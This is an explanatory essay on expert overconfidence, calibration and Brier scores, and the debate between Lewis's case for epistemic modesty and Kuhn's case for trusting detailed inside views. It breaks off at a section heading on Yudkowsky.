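# Expert overconfidence, selective memory of unconventional beliefs, and whether caution is the better default

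## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Overconfidence is having more confidence in a judgement, or in oneself, than the facts justify. Psychologists and economists study it because so many decisions depend on people's sense of being right, and researchers have used it to explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. It also matters when someone reads up on a subject, reaches a conclusion that most informed people reject, such as that a popular drug does not work or that house prices are about to fall, and has to decide how far to trust their own judgement. If people are generally too sure of themselves, backing down may be sensible. But a person who always backs down will never be right when the majority is wrong, and the research may exaggerate how overconfident people are. The person could also check their own record instead of relying on what is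 true of people in general.

Choosing between these responses takes some care with the word itself, because researchers have used it for several different mistakes.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) reviewed the research and separated three errors that earlier authors had often treated as one.

Overestimation is thinking that one's performance or ability is better than it is. A student who believes she got five quiz answers right when she got three has overestimated her score. Collins's *Overconfident about overconfidence* gives the example of professional golfers, who typically believe they sink around 75% of their six-foot putts when the average is closer to 55%.

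Overplacement is overestimating how good one is relative to others. The standard example, which Collins also cites, is that 93% of American drivers rate themselves better than average. Most drivers could be better than the mean if a few terrible ones dragged it down, but at most half can be better than the median driver. If the drivers meant the median, at least 43% of them were wrong.

Overprecision is being too sure that a particular belief or estimate is correct. A traveller who is certain that his train leaves at 9:15 may just be unlucky if it leaves at 9:05. But if one in five of the things he is certain about is false, he is overprecise. In *The End of Overconfidence*, Krueger and Heck call overprecision the least intuitive of the three kinds of overconfidence, since people do not normally attach a margin of error to what they say.

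For someone who disagrees with most informed people, the main concern is overprecision, because they need to know how sure to be of one belief. Overplacement also matters if their confidence depends on assuming they reason better than the people on the other side. But Moore and Healy found that roughly 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence had examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and 5% overplacement.

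A person can easily show one kind of overconfidence without the others. Moore and Healy had 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University take 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, ranging from easy to very hard. After each quiz, participants guessed their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant, and they earned money for accurate guesses. On the easy quizzes they averaged 8.9 out of 10, underestimated their own scores by about 0.2 of a point, and overplaced themselves by about 0.5. On the hard quizzes they averaged 0.7, overestimated their scores by 0.8, and underplaced themselves by 1.4, so they thought they had done a bit better than they had, but worse than other people.

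Moore and Healy's explanation relies on limited information and doesn't require vanity. Before seeing a quiz, participants expected to score a little over 5. After taking a hard one, they had a rough idea of how badly they had done, so they lowered their estimate, but not all the way to their actual score. They knew even less about how everyone else had done, so they lowered their estimate of others' scores by less. Participants were also overprecise at every level of difficulty. Across all the quizzes, the ranges of scores they were about 90% sure of contained the true score only 73% of the time.

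Researchers still dispute how far the three kinds of overconfidence go together in one person. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* found that they often do not occur together, and *Overconfidence over the lifespan* likewise argues that they do not reflect one underlying trait. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, disagree. They accept that correlations between single measures tend to be modest. But using methods from the study of personality traits, they found a common core of overconfidence that was stable over time. Both findings can be true, since two measures may share a cause and still predict each other poorly. In practice, showing one kind of overconfidence is only weak evidence that a person is prone to another.

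### Two standard tests

One way to test overprecision is to ask people for probabilities. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), an early review of the field, illustrates this with a question about absinthe. A researcher can ask people for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the statement "absinthe is a precious stone" is true. Another option is to ask whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur, and have people pick the likelier answer and say how sure they are. In that version nobody should go below 50%, since anyone who does should have picked the other answer.

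The researcher then checks whether the probabilities match the facts, which is called calibration. When a well-calibrated person calls claims 80% likely, 80% of them turn out to be true. If only 70% are true, the person is overconfident, and if 95% are true, the person is underconfident. A single answer can't settle whether someone is well calibrated, because three in ten claims that a person calls 70% likely should turn out to be false.

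Moore and Healy object that the two-answer version cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Being too sure of an answer means overrating both one's performance on that question and the precision of one's knowledge. A person cannot be too sure of having got it wrong, because that would be excessive confidence in the other answer. About 74% of the studies of overestimation measured it item by item, with questions of this sort. Moore and Healy asked people to estimate their total score on a quiz, which helps to distinguish the two.

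In the other standard test, people give ranges. A forum post co-written by Mandelkern gives typical questions, such as how many people lived in the United Kingdom in 2020, how far Boston is from San Francisco, and how tall an aircraft carrier is. For each one, the person gives the narrowest range that they are 90% sure contains the true figure. Over a hundred questions, about ninety ranges should contain it. Other researchers ask for a low figure and a high one, with a 1% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 1% chance that it is above the high one. Lichtenstein and colleagues reported that between 20% and 50% of true values fell outside those limits, when only 2% should have.

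In Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (2004), people were far more overconfident when they gave ranges than when they chose between two answers. Their ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, given how much they knew. The degree of overconfidence also varied greatly with how the researchers asked for the range. So a claim that people are overconfident by some amount means little unless we know which test produced the number.

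Another weakness of the range test is that someone who knows nothing can get a good calibration score. Nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one will capture the truth nine times out of ten.

### Reading a calibration curve

Researchers usually present the results of the probability test as a curve. They collect many probability judgements on questions whose answers they know or will soon know, and group the judgements by probability (everything from 60% to 69%, for example). For each group, they plot the share that proved true against the average probability that people gave. If people are perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal.

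A worked example from Kolassa, a forecasting researcher, has 64 forecasts in five groups:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This curve stays close to the diagonal in the middle but departs from it at the ends, where two of the eight events that the forecaster called impossible happened and one of the eight called certain did not. According to a forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, points below the diagonal mean that the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean that they were too low. Overconfidence puts points below the line at the top of the scale, because the forecaster was too sure that things would happen, and above it at the bottom, because the forecaster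 was too sure that they would not.

The number of forecasts behind each point also matters. With eight forecasts in a group, a single different outcome moves the point by 12.5 percentage points, so the wobbles at the ends of Kolassa's curve could easily be due to chance. Researchers often address this by pooling many people's answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that pooling can hide differences between individuals, and calibration is a property of individuals.

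### The Brier score

Curves are hard to compare with each other, so forecasters also want a single number. The most common is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, the worst possible is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) set out the original version for rain forecasts. That version adds the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large.

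Suppose someone calls each of ten claims 90% likely and six prove true. The squared error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for each true claim and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 for each false one, so the average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. The average would have been 0.24 if they had called every claim 60% likely, and 0.25 if they had called every claim 50% likely.

So a person with some real knowledge can score worse than one who admits to having none. On claims a guesser would get right half the time, someone who gets 60% right knows a little, but saying 90% gives them a worse score than saying 50% would. Someone who says 90% has to be right more than 70% of the time to score better than someone who says 50%.

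If a person says *p* for a group of claims and a share *f* of them proves true, the average Brier score is (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The first term penalizes miscalibration, and the second doesn't depend on *p*. A person who believes the chance is *f* can therefore expect the best score by saying *f*, and gains nothing by exaggerating. Brier thought a forecaster was "fooling nobody but himself" if he put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

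Good forecasting requires both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to tell likelier claims from less likely ones. If six of the ten claims are true, a person who says 60% for every claim is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished any claim from any other. Here are five ways of answering those ten claims. Each score is 0.24, plus the penalty for poor calibration, minus the credit for resolution.

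| What the person says | Penalty | Credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.01 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four true), 40% for five (two true) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 55% for the six true claims, 45% for the four false ones | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The last person in the table sorts the claims perfectly but is far too timid. The person above sorts them only roughly but has exactly the right level of confidence. Their scores are almost the same, so readers can't tell from the score alone what either person needs to fix. Timidity or overconfidence is easier to correct than poor sorting, since a person who learns that their 55% means "almost certainly" can start saying so, while a person who cannot tell the claims apart has to learn more about the subject. In Kolassa's example, where the total score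 is 0.199, miscalibration worsens the score by only 0.012 and sorting improves it by 0.061.

Brier scores are comparable only on the same questions. As the CAWCR guide points out, the rarer an event, the easier it is to get a good score without any skill. Someone who forecasts 2% for each of a long series of events that happen 2% of the time will score about 0.02, which looks excellent but may reflect only knowledge of how rare the events are.

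### Experts and outliers

Much of the argument about overconfidence concerns experts, but researchers do not agree on who counts as one. The review *Are experts overconfident?* (2023) found that studies define experts by their experience, by their scores on tests of knowledge, or by a job title or professional degree. A newly qualified doctor, for example, is an expert by the third definition but perhaps not by the others. The choice of definition affects the results. The review found overprecision in all three groups, but overestimation more consistently in experts defined by experience or titles than in those defined by tested knowledge.

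An outlier belief is one that departs from what most informed people or the relevant experts think. The departure can be a matter of degree: if most economists put the chance of a recession next year at 10%, someone who says 60% holds an outlier belief. The share of a person's outlier beliefs that prove right is their hit rate. (Weather forecasters use the same phrase for the share of actual events that they predicted, which anyone can push to 100% by forecasting rain every day.)

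A low hit rate does not by itself show overconfidence. Suppose a person has ten outlier beliefs and three prove right. If they had called each belief 90% likely, their Brier score would be a poor 0.57. If they had called each 30% likely, it would be 0.21, which is better than the 0.27 of experts who put all ten at 5%. In that second case, the person was right to take the ideas more seriously than the experts did.

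There are two ways to estimate how likely such a belief is to begin with. Taking the inside view means judging a case by modelling its details, and taking the outside view means judging it by how similar cases usually turn out. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they add up the days for the plumber, the tiler and the electrician, and the outside view when they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. For an outlier belief, the inside view means weighing the arguments for it, and the outside view means asking how often similar beliefs, held by people like oneself, have proved right.

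The most relevant figure for the outside view would be the person's own hit rate, but few people keep a written record, so most have to estimate it from memory. Hindsight bias can distort that estimate, because people who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, or that they had given it a higher probability than they did. So can selective recall, which is remembering some kinds of past events, such as successes, more often than others.

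## The case for caution as the default

In late 2022, users of the technology forum Hacker News discussed Ben Kuhn's essay *Be less scared of overconfidence*, which urged readers to rely more on their own understanding of a situation and less on rules like "experts are usually right". One anonymous commenter suspected that memory was misleading people. They remember the unconventional beliefs they regret ignoring, the commenter wrote, but tend to forget the foolish-seeming ideas that really were foolish. The commenter thought a great many people might therefore do better with the opposite advice, to "be more scared of overconfidence, because you know less than you think", and added that research on cognitive biases and the poor performance of experts in many fields tend to support this.

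The comment is only a few sentences long, and its argument has several steps:

1. People decide how far to trust a new outlier belief partly by remembering how their earlier ones turned out. (Empirical.)
2. They remember the ones that proved right, especially those they failed to act on, better than the ones that proved wrong. (Empirical.)
3. So the hit rate they remember is higher than their real one. (This follows from what comes before.)
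4. They don't correct for the difference, so they trust new outlier beliefs too much. (Empirical.)
5. Research on biases and on experts also suggests that people know less than they think. (Empirical, and independent of memory.)
6. So many people should be more cautious than they are. (Partly a value judgement, since it depends on how bad it is to miss a good idea compared with acting on a bad one.)

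Suppose someone has had twenty unconventional beliefs and four proved right. If she remembers all four successes but only four of the sixteen failures, she will think that half of her unconventional beliefs prove right, when the true figure is one in five. This could happen because a bad idea that she wisely dropped leaves little to remember. But it would take experiments to show whether memory really works this way, and the commenter cites none.

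Expert overconfidence could also be an argument against caution. If professionals are often wrong, an amateur who disagrees with them has less reason to doubt their own view. To justify caution, the commenter also needs to show that the amateur is even less reliable.

### Lewis's argument for modesty

Gregory Lewis, a former doctor who researches catastrophic biological risks, tries to show that caution is the better default in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). His argument doesn't depend on selective memory, so it would apply even to someone who remembered every prediction they had made.

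Almost everyone accepts some modesty about their own judgement. If you think the bins go out on Thursday but all your neighbours have put theirs out on Tuesday, you probably have the day wrong. Lewis goes much further. He thinks that on nearly every question, a person's credence (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability) should follow the opinions of people who are at least as well placed to judge, with the person's own conviction counting as just one more opinion.

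Lewis starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally good at forming accurate beliefs about the question. They are looking at a tree. After sharing all their reasons, Adam thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks there is a 40% chance. Oliver knows nothing about the tree, but he knows their estimates and that they are peers. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are peers, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too. The fact that Adam's opinion is his own is not evidence about the tree.

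Brier scores, where lower is better, show what Oliver gains by splitting the difference:

| | Adam (80%) | Beatrice (40%) | Average of their two scores | Oliver (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tree is an oak | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| The tree is not an oak | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Either Adam or Beatrice always beats Oliver on a given tree, but nobody knows in advance which one. If Adam and Beatrice score equally well over many trees, Oliver will score better than either of them.

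Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already accounts for what he knows about leaves, so he doesn't discard that knowledge by moving to 60%, though he may feel that he does. If he then nudges the figure back up because the leaves still look convincing, he counts them twice.

Lewis admits that a simple average isn't always the best way to combine two opinions. Suppose two people each see a different one of two coins, and both coins show heads. Each person puts the chance that both are heads at 50%, so the average is also 50%. But once they share their estimates, each can work out that the other saw heads, because anyone who saw tails would have said 0%, so the right answer is 100%. Averaging fails here, but neither person has a reason to prefer their own estimate.

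Combining opinions helps more as the number of peers grows. If people's guesses scatter around the true value, the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of guesses. Ten guesses cut it to about a third, and a hundred cut it to a tenth. This requires people's mistakes to be independent, so a hundred people who have all read the same misleading article may do no better than one.

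Lewis thinks the case for deferring is stronger still when the other side knows more. He compares the amateur's brain to a sundial and the expert's to an atomic clock. The sundial adds almost nothing once you have read the clock. His rule of thumb is to find the people most likely to know the answer, such as economists for a question about the minimum wage. He would believe them if they agree and have little confidence in any answer if they don't.

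People who reject a consensus often think they have a "silver bullet", a single argument that settles the matter. Someone who has taken an introductory economics course may think a minimum wage must reduce employment, because firms will dismiss workers who produce less than the wage. But economists know this argument, and Lewis cites a poll in which 38 American experts were fairly evenly divided on whether a higher minimum wage would hurt employment among low-skilled workers. The experts probably know other things that the student doesn't.

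Sometimes the experts haven't heard a contrarian's argument. Lewis says the argument should persuade them once they do, so the contrarian's confidence should match their best forecast of how far the experts would move. He suggests that a contrarian and a sceptic could pay an expert to read the argument. The sceptic covers the fee if the expert changes their mind significantly, and the contrarian covers it otherwise.

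The test is only useful if experts respond to good arguments, and many critics of experts think that bias stops them. Lewis asks these critics, "How are you better?" If political bias distorts economists' views, it probably distorts amateurs' views of economics as well, and the economists still know more. A poor record of prediction removes one of the experts' advantages, but it doesn't put the critic ahead unless the critic's own record is better. So the expert failures the Hacker News commenter mentions are not enough to justify trusting oneself instead.

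Lewis wants people to work out what an ideal observer would believe, meaning someone with all the relevant information and perfect judgement. He imagines a population of such observers who wake up with various biases and gaps in their knowledge, and no longer agree. To recover their original view, they would look for patterns in their disagreements. If the less impaired among them tended to have higher credences, they would extrapolate the trend, and if one group had an obvious bias, they would correct for it. The result is an idealised expert consensus, which may differ from what most experts currently think, so Lewis doesn't want people to simply poll everyone with the right job title.

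Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, reject this approach, and critics often point to mavericks who turned out to be right. Lewis replies that modesty only has to do better on average. He describes even the most admired contrarians as "epistemic venture capitalists", who are right more often than chance but wrong more often than not. He bases this on his impression of the people he has observed and gives no count. But he accepts that when a contrarian with a good record attacks a consensus, everyone should become somewhat less confident in it.

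### The philosophy of peer disagreement

Lewis draws on a debate among philosophers about how to respond when an equally capable and well-informed person disagrees with you. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), Adam Elga defends the equal weight view, on which you should think the other person is as likely to be right as you are.

Elga imagines that you and a friend judge the winners of a long series of horse races, and that you start out thinking she is as good a judge as you are. Nobody tells you the results. If you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right each time you disagreed, then after a hundred disagreements you would expect to have been right about seventy times. You could conclude that you were the better judge, although you had learned only that the two of you disagreed. Elga thinks this is absurd and concludes that you weren't entitled to that confidence.

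David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the example of a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should find the two answers about equally likely. Neither can use their own answer to conclude that the other made the mistake, because that relies on the calculation in dispute. He argues that you should judge who is more likely to be wrong without using your reasoning on the disputed question.

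This doesn't mean giving way to every strange answer. If the friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, you can keep your answer. You have checked yours against the total, which is a much more reliable test than mental arithmetic, and she probably hasn't checked hers.

Thomas Kelly (2010) makes the main philosophical objection in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*. He argues that the equal weight view lets two people who have both misread the evidence make their beliefs reasonable just by averaging them, and that it treats the person who read the evidence correctly no differently from the one who didn't. Kelly thinks people should consider both the original evidence and the opinions about it. He is right that the original evidence still matters, but the person who misread it usually feels just as sure as the one who got it right, so advice to stick with a correct reading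 is hard to follow.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), which starts from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If ideally rational people have the same priors, meaning that they would believe the same things given the same information, they can't go on disagreeing once they are fully aware of each other's opinions. Suppose John and Mary see a car speed away, and he thinks it was an old tan Ford while she thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Each opinion is evidence of what that person saw, so they should keep adjusting until they agree.

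Real people often go on disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson think this is because each person assumes, without much evidence, that they reason better than others, which is overplacement applied to reasoning. Yet people criticise the same habit in others, which is why Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. They think people are usually deceiving themselves rather than lying. Their argument suggests that something has gone wrong when two people persistently disagree, but it doesn't show that the person with the unusual belief is at fault.

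### Who the experts are

People who want to defer to better judges first have to decide who those judges are. If they can't trust their own judgement, it is unclear why they should trust it to choose the experts. They could consult experts on expertise, but they would have to choose those too. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how one should rate an adviser.

Elga argues that how people rate advisers limits how much they have to defer to them. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on abortion and doesn't have to meet her halfway. Elga therefore doesn't have to say that people should suspend judgement on everything controversial, but his view also allows people to discount those who disagree with them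 most. Lewis says he has no particularly strong political views, because controversy itself is a reason not to be confident.

Lewis accepts that nobody can begin without some judgement of their own. He compares this to science, where researchers now learn most things from instruments but had to start with their senses. People can begin with a rough idea of who knows what and revise it later.

It can still be hard to decide which experts to defer to. Most people believe in God, most philosophers don't, and most philosophers of religion do. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, and the Manhattan Project physicists would have disagreed. Lewis suggests checking whether either group persuaded the other, or which one a well-informed third party believed. In this case, the American and German governments both took the physicists'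 view seriously. He concedes that such checks start to look like the inside view again, and that they give people plenty of room to reach the answer they wanted.

Lewis argued about this at a 2018 conference with Oliver Habryka, who works on the design of online discussion platforms. Habryka agreed with much of Lewis's philosophy but thought people would apply it badly. He said that superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events, very often beat specialists despite having little specialist knowledge. Lewis answered that a modest person should then defer to the superforecasters, since what counts is accuracy, not status. He added that a typical member of the audience was probably not a superforecaster.

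Habryka and Lewis disagreed most clearly about Iraq. Habryka imagined someone who had searched online for a while and decided, contrary to the CIA, that Iraq had no chemical weapons. He would give a stranger who said this perhaps a 20% or 30% chance of being right, because he knew of no experts who reliably answered such questions correctly. He would take a friend more seriously if he had seen the friend reason well. Lewis thought a couple of hours of searching should count for almost nothing, whoever did it, and that Habryka was overrating the people around him.

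Inspectors found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion, so the friend in the example would have been right. But people remember the case because the intelligence agencies got it wrong, which is the kind of selection the Hacker News commenter warned about. The friend's record on many such questions would be a better test, and Lewis asked how carefully Habryka had checked the records of the people he trusted.

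Habryka also objected that people can do much better than adopting the average expert opinion, because they can study how each expert reasons. Lewis agreed. He was defending deference as an improvement on what most people do, which is to read a little and trust their first impression.

### What happens if everyone defers

If everyone takes their opinions from everyone else, nobody looks for new evidence and mistakes can spread. Habryka compared this to a stampede, in which people mostly pay attention to what others are doing.

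Lewis shows how deference can also distort an average. Suppose that Adam's own estimate is 80%, Beatrice's is 40% and Charlie's is 40%, so the average is about 53%. But Beatrice has already averaged her estimate with Adam's, and announces 60%. Charlie averages 80%, 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%, because he has counted Adam's estimate one and a half times and Beatrice's only half a time.

Lewis's solution is for people to track two figures. One is their impression, which is how likely the claim seems from their own reading of the evidence. The other is their all-things-considered belief, which also accounts for what everyone else thinks. In the example, Beatrice's impression is 40% and her all-things-considered belief is 60%. She should usually tell other people her impression, so that they can combine it with their own, and keep the other figure for herself.

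A modest person can still do original work. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who develops his own theories independently of the mainstream but says that a dictator should implement the consensus policy, even if the dictator is Sumner himself. Habryka gave the example of a mathematics student who reacts to a strange axiom with disbelief. He thought this made for better mathematicians than dutiful acceptance does. Lewis did not object, as long as the student would give a different answer when something important depended on it. He complained that most people give the same answer in both situations.

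He admits that the solution may be difficult to live with. Few people may be able to spend years on a theory they think is probably wrong, and some important discoveries may need overconfident researchers. He treats that as a downside for the research community to limit, not as a reason to admire overconfidence. In practice, experts also rarely say which of the two figures they are giving, so someone who averages their opinions can't tell how many have already deferred to each other.

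### Whether modesty defeats itself

Modesty also gives people a reason to doubt modesty. Brian Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that not everyone believes the equal weight view. Anyone who does must therefore become less confident in it when a peer rejects it. Lewis's version is more vulnerable to this problem because he tells people to follow the experts, and he concedes that only a minority of epistemologists hold views like his.

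Christensen supports moving one's beliefs towards those of peers who disagree. He told 3:16 AM, a philosophy interview site, that he was significantly less confident in this position than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but he suspected that he was still a bit more confident than the position allowed.

Lewis replies that his opponents may be arguing about what a person is entitled to believe, in which case they could still agree that deferring makes people more accurate. He adds that other theories, including milder forms of modesty, also run into trouble when applied to themselves. And even if a modest person shouldn't believe in modesty, modesty could still be true. He recommends modesty about everything except modesty itself, and calls this inelegant.

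The exception is awkward. Lewis keeps a belief because he finds the arguments for it convincing, although many philosophers know and reject them, which is close to what he tells the economics student not to do. But this objection only shows that it is hard to be consistently modest about modesty. Splitting the difference would improve Adam's and Beatrice's scores just as much even if every philosopher advised against it.

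## The case for worrying less about overconfidence

When Ben Kuhn was a 22-year-old programmer at a small technology company called Theorem, he had to decide whether to move to another called Wave. Both paid mostly in shares, so he tried to estimate what the shares were worth. Venture capitalists had already valued both companies. Kuhn assumed that reputable investors get prices about right, and that most people who think they can do better are overconfident. So he multiplied each company's valuation by the fraction he would own, and Theorem's shares came out worth more.

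He joined Wave anyway, for other reasons, and seven years later its shares had turned out to be worth far more. In *Be less scared of overconfidence* (2022), the essay the Hacker News commenter was answering, he says he thinks that nobody could have been certain of this, but that he ignored most of what he knew. The investors had settled on their valuations after a couple of one-hour meetings. Kuhn had worked at Theorem for a year, his partner at the time had worked at Wave for nine months, and he had spent more time with Wave's founders in job interviews alone than the investors had. Wave was gaining users about as fast as any company its investors had seen. Theorem was short of sales, and its founders were busy with side projects such as hiring machine-learning interns, including Kuhn.

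His other example is from January 2020, when people on Twitter were panicking about a new respiratory disease in Wuhan. Respected officials and commentators were mocking them, and Kuhn knew that experts are usually right when internet amateurs disagree with them. But his own simple model suggested the disease would be very hard to stop, because cases were growing exponentially and people without symptoms could infect others. If cases double every five days, a hundred of them become 6,400 in a month and about 400,000 in two. The experts rarely answered this argument, and some didn't seem to understand exponential growth. Kuhn thought about stocking up on beans, but he didn't bet on a stock market crash, because share prices weren't falling and most people can't beat the market. Some people who did bet on one made a lot of money.

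### Rules that ignore the details

Kuhn calls rules like "experts are usually right" and "90% of startups fail" low-information heuristics, because people can apply them while knowing almost nothing about the case. He thinks they are a good starting point for someone with little expertise or time. But he objects to people relying on them even when they know a case well, and using them to discourage anyone with an ambitious plan.

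He accepts that the rules have advantages. Most people who think they can beat the market or the experts are wrong. Anyone can cite a study to show that most startups fail, but it takes a long argument to show that investors are underrating an epidemic. Non-experts can use the rules, which helps forecasters who have to answer questions on many subjects. A simple rule also leaves less room for wishful thinking than a detailed argument does.

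But the rules depend on conditions that people seldom check. The efficient market hypothesis, for example, holds that prices already reflect all available information, which makes the market hard to beat. Kuhn lists four conditions it requires: trading must be cheap, and well-informed traders must have enough money to correct a wrong price, access to the relevant information, and a way to profit from the mistake. Startups fail several of these conditions. Raising money is slow and expensive, and investors often miss important facts. Nobody can bet against an overpriced startup, so its valuation can stay too high. Kuhn adds that some venture capitalists consistently beat the rest.

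Whether to trust experts depends on which experts they are. Kuhn mentions the Sokal hoax, in which an academic journal published a physicist's deliberately nonsensical article. He also says that only 21% of doctors can work out how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive test. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 9% of healthy people. Then only about one in eleven people who test positive has the disease. A patient who can do this calculation may be right to disagree with a doctor about what a result means, though that doesn't make the patient better at medicine.

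Kuhn has a similar objection to the outside view. Someone who judges a startup by the success rate of all startups ignores how fast it is growing, how large its market is and how determined its founders are. Comparing it only with similar startups is difficult because companies guard their growth figures closely and nobody has a good measure of determination. One reader of the essay had worked for a consulting firm that scored startups after a one-hour interview and some background research. Over ten years of scores, the companies with the highest marks were two to four times as likely to succeed. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a little detail can improve a forecast a lot. Even so, a company whose chance of success rises from 10% to 40% is still more likely to fail.

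The rules are especially bad at finding exceptions, because most members of any group are unexceptional and someone who always goes by the group average will never pick out the ones that aren't. Kuhn thinks the best jobs, companies and partners are dramatically better than typical ones, and estimates that joining Wave was about ten times better for him than staying at Theorem would have been.

Kuhn also thinks people should fear underconfidence more than overconfidence. When overconfident people try things and fail, others laugh at them, but nobody finds out what an underconfident person's missed opportunities would have been worth. He believes these hidden losses are larger, a claim that depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

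His practical advice is more cautious than his title suggests. He tells people to work out in detail how the thing they are judging works, and to think very hard, because most inside views are wrong. They should look for the best arguments against their conclusion and try to answer them. He would still use low-information heuristics, but as a stress test. For example, someone starting a company should take "90% of startups fail" as a reason to find out why startups fail and prepare for those problems. He also recommends ambitious attempts when failure would do little harm and success would be worth a lot.

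### How strong evidence can be

Some people start from the average and adjust it. If one startup in ten succeeds, they might give a company with determined founders a 15% chance. Kuhn thinks such adjustments are usually too small, and quotes Mark Xu's *Strong evidence is common* to explain why.

Xu's argument uses Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow with odds. Odds of 1 to 99 mean that a claim has one chance in 100 of being true, or a probability of 1%. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

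Someone once asked Mark Xu his name, and he told them. The odds that a stranger has that name are at best about 1 to 1,000,000. Xu guesses that after hearing it, the other person would have bet at 20 to 1 that it was the name on his driving licence. For the odds to change that much, his answer must have had a likelihood ratio of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

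Xu then supposes that only the top 1% of stock traders make money, and says that a trader needs evidence of 200 to 1 to be 50% sure of being among them. In fact 99 to 1 is enough, because the odds start at 1 to 99, and 200 to 1 would make the trader about 67% sure. Correcting this mistake helps his argument, since the trader needs less evidence than he says. He adds that about 12% of people aren't overconfident, and that an hour or so of calibration training might give someone evidence of 50 to 1 that they are much less overconfident than average.

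| Claim | Odds before | Evidence | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This stranger is Mark Xu | 1 to 1,000,000 | 20,000,000 to 1 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| This trader is in the top 1% | 1 to 99 | 99 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| This trader is in the top 1% | 1 to 99 | 200 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| This person is not overconfident | 12 to 88 | 50 to 1 | 7 to 1 | 87% |

The arithmetic doesn't show how a trader would get evidence of 99 to 1. One reader suggested a year of excellent returns. Satvik Beri, a data scientist whose reply Xu's page reproduces, disagreed because markets behave in much the same way for long periods, so a strategy that works for a year may only be average the next. According to Beri, studies of hedge funds have found that five years of performance is almost no help in predicting the year after. If nine in ten top traders have an excellent year in a rising market,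 but so do two in ten of the others, the likelihood ratio is only 4.5 to 1, which raises a trader's chance of being in the top 1% from 1% to about 4%.

Beri also warned against combining small clues as if they were independent. If a trader has seven independent signs of skill, each worth 2 to 1, together they are worth 128 to 1, which is enough to make it more likely than not that the trader is in the top 1%. But if all seven came from the same rising market, they may be worth little more than one sign, which would leave that chance at about 2%. Beri thinks people make mistakes in both directions, rounding strong evidence down to a figure that sounds reasonable and counting weak evidence several times.

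Another reader, Marcello Herreshoff, noticed that strong evidence usually makes an unlikely idea plausible but rarely makes a plausible idea certain. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, no licence could make anyone more than 99.9% sure of Xu's name.

The strength of evidence also depends on the type of question. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a short parody of Xu's post, imagines asking someone whether they are evil. Hearing "no" provides very little evidence, since an evil person would probably say the same. The parody ends with a serious claim that strong evidence is common when sources are mostly honest and there are many possible answers, as with names and capital cities. Evidence is often weak when the source may be lying or stupid, particularly on yes-or-no questions.

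Outlier beliefs often fall into the second group. For example, an amateur might be convinced by an argument for a claim that experts give a 5% chance. If arguments convince this person 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, being convinced multiplies the odds by 4, which raises the chance to 17%. To reach even odds, they would have to be convinced only about 4% of the time when the claim is false. Xu gives a related warning in *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, an earlier version of the same material, that if a question is confusing enough for him to do the calculation explicitly, the evidence probably isn't very strong.

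So Kuhn's advice works best when a person has facts that others lack, such as those learned from a year inside Theorem, rather than a persuasive article that the experts have also read.

### Yudkowsky's attack on modesty

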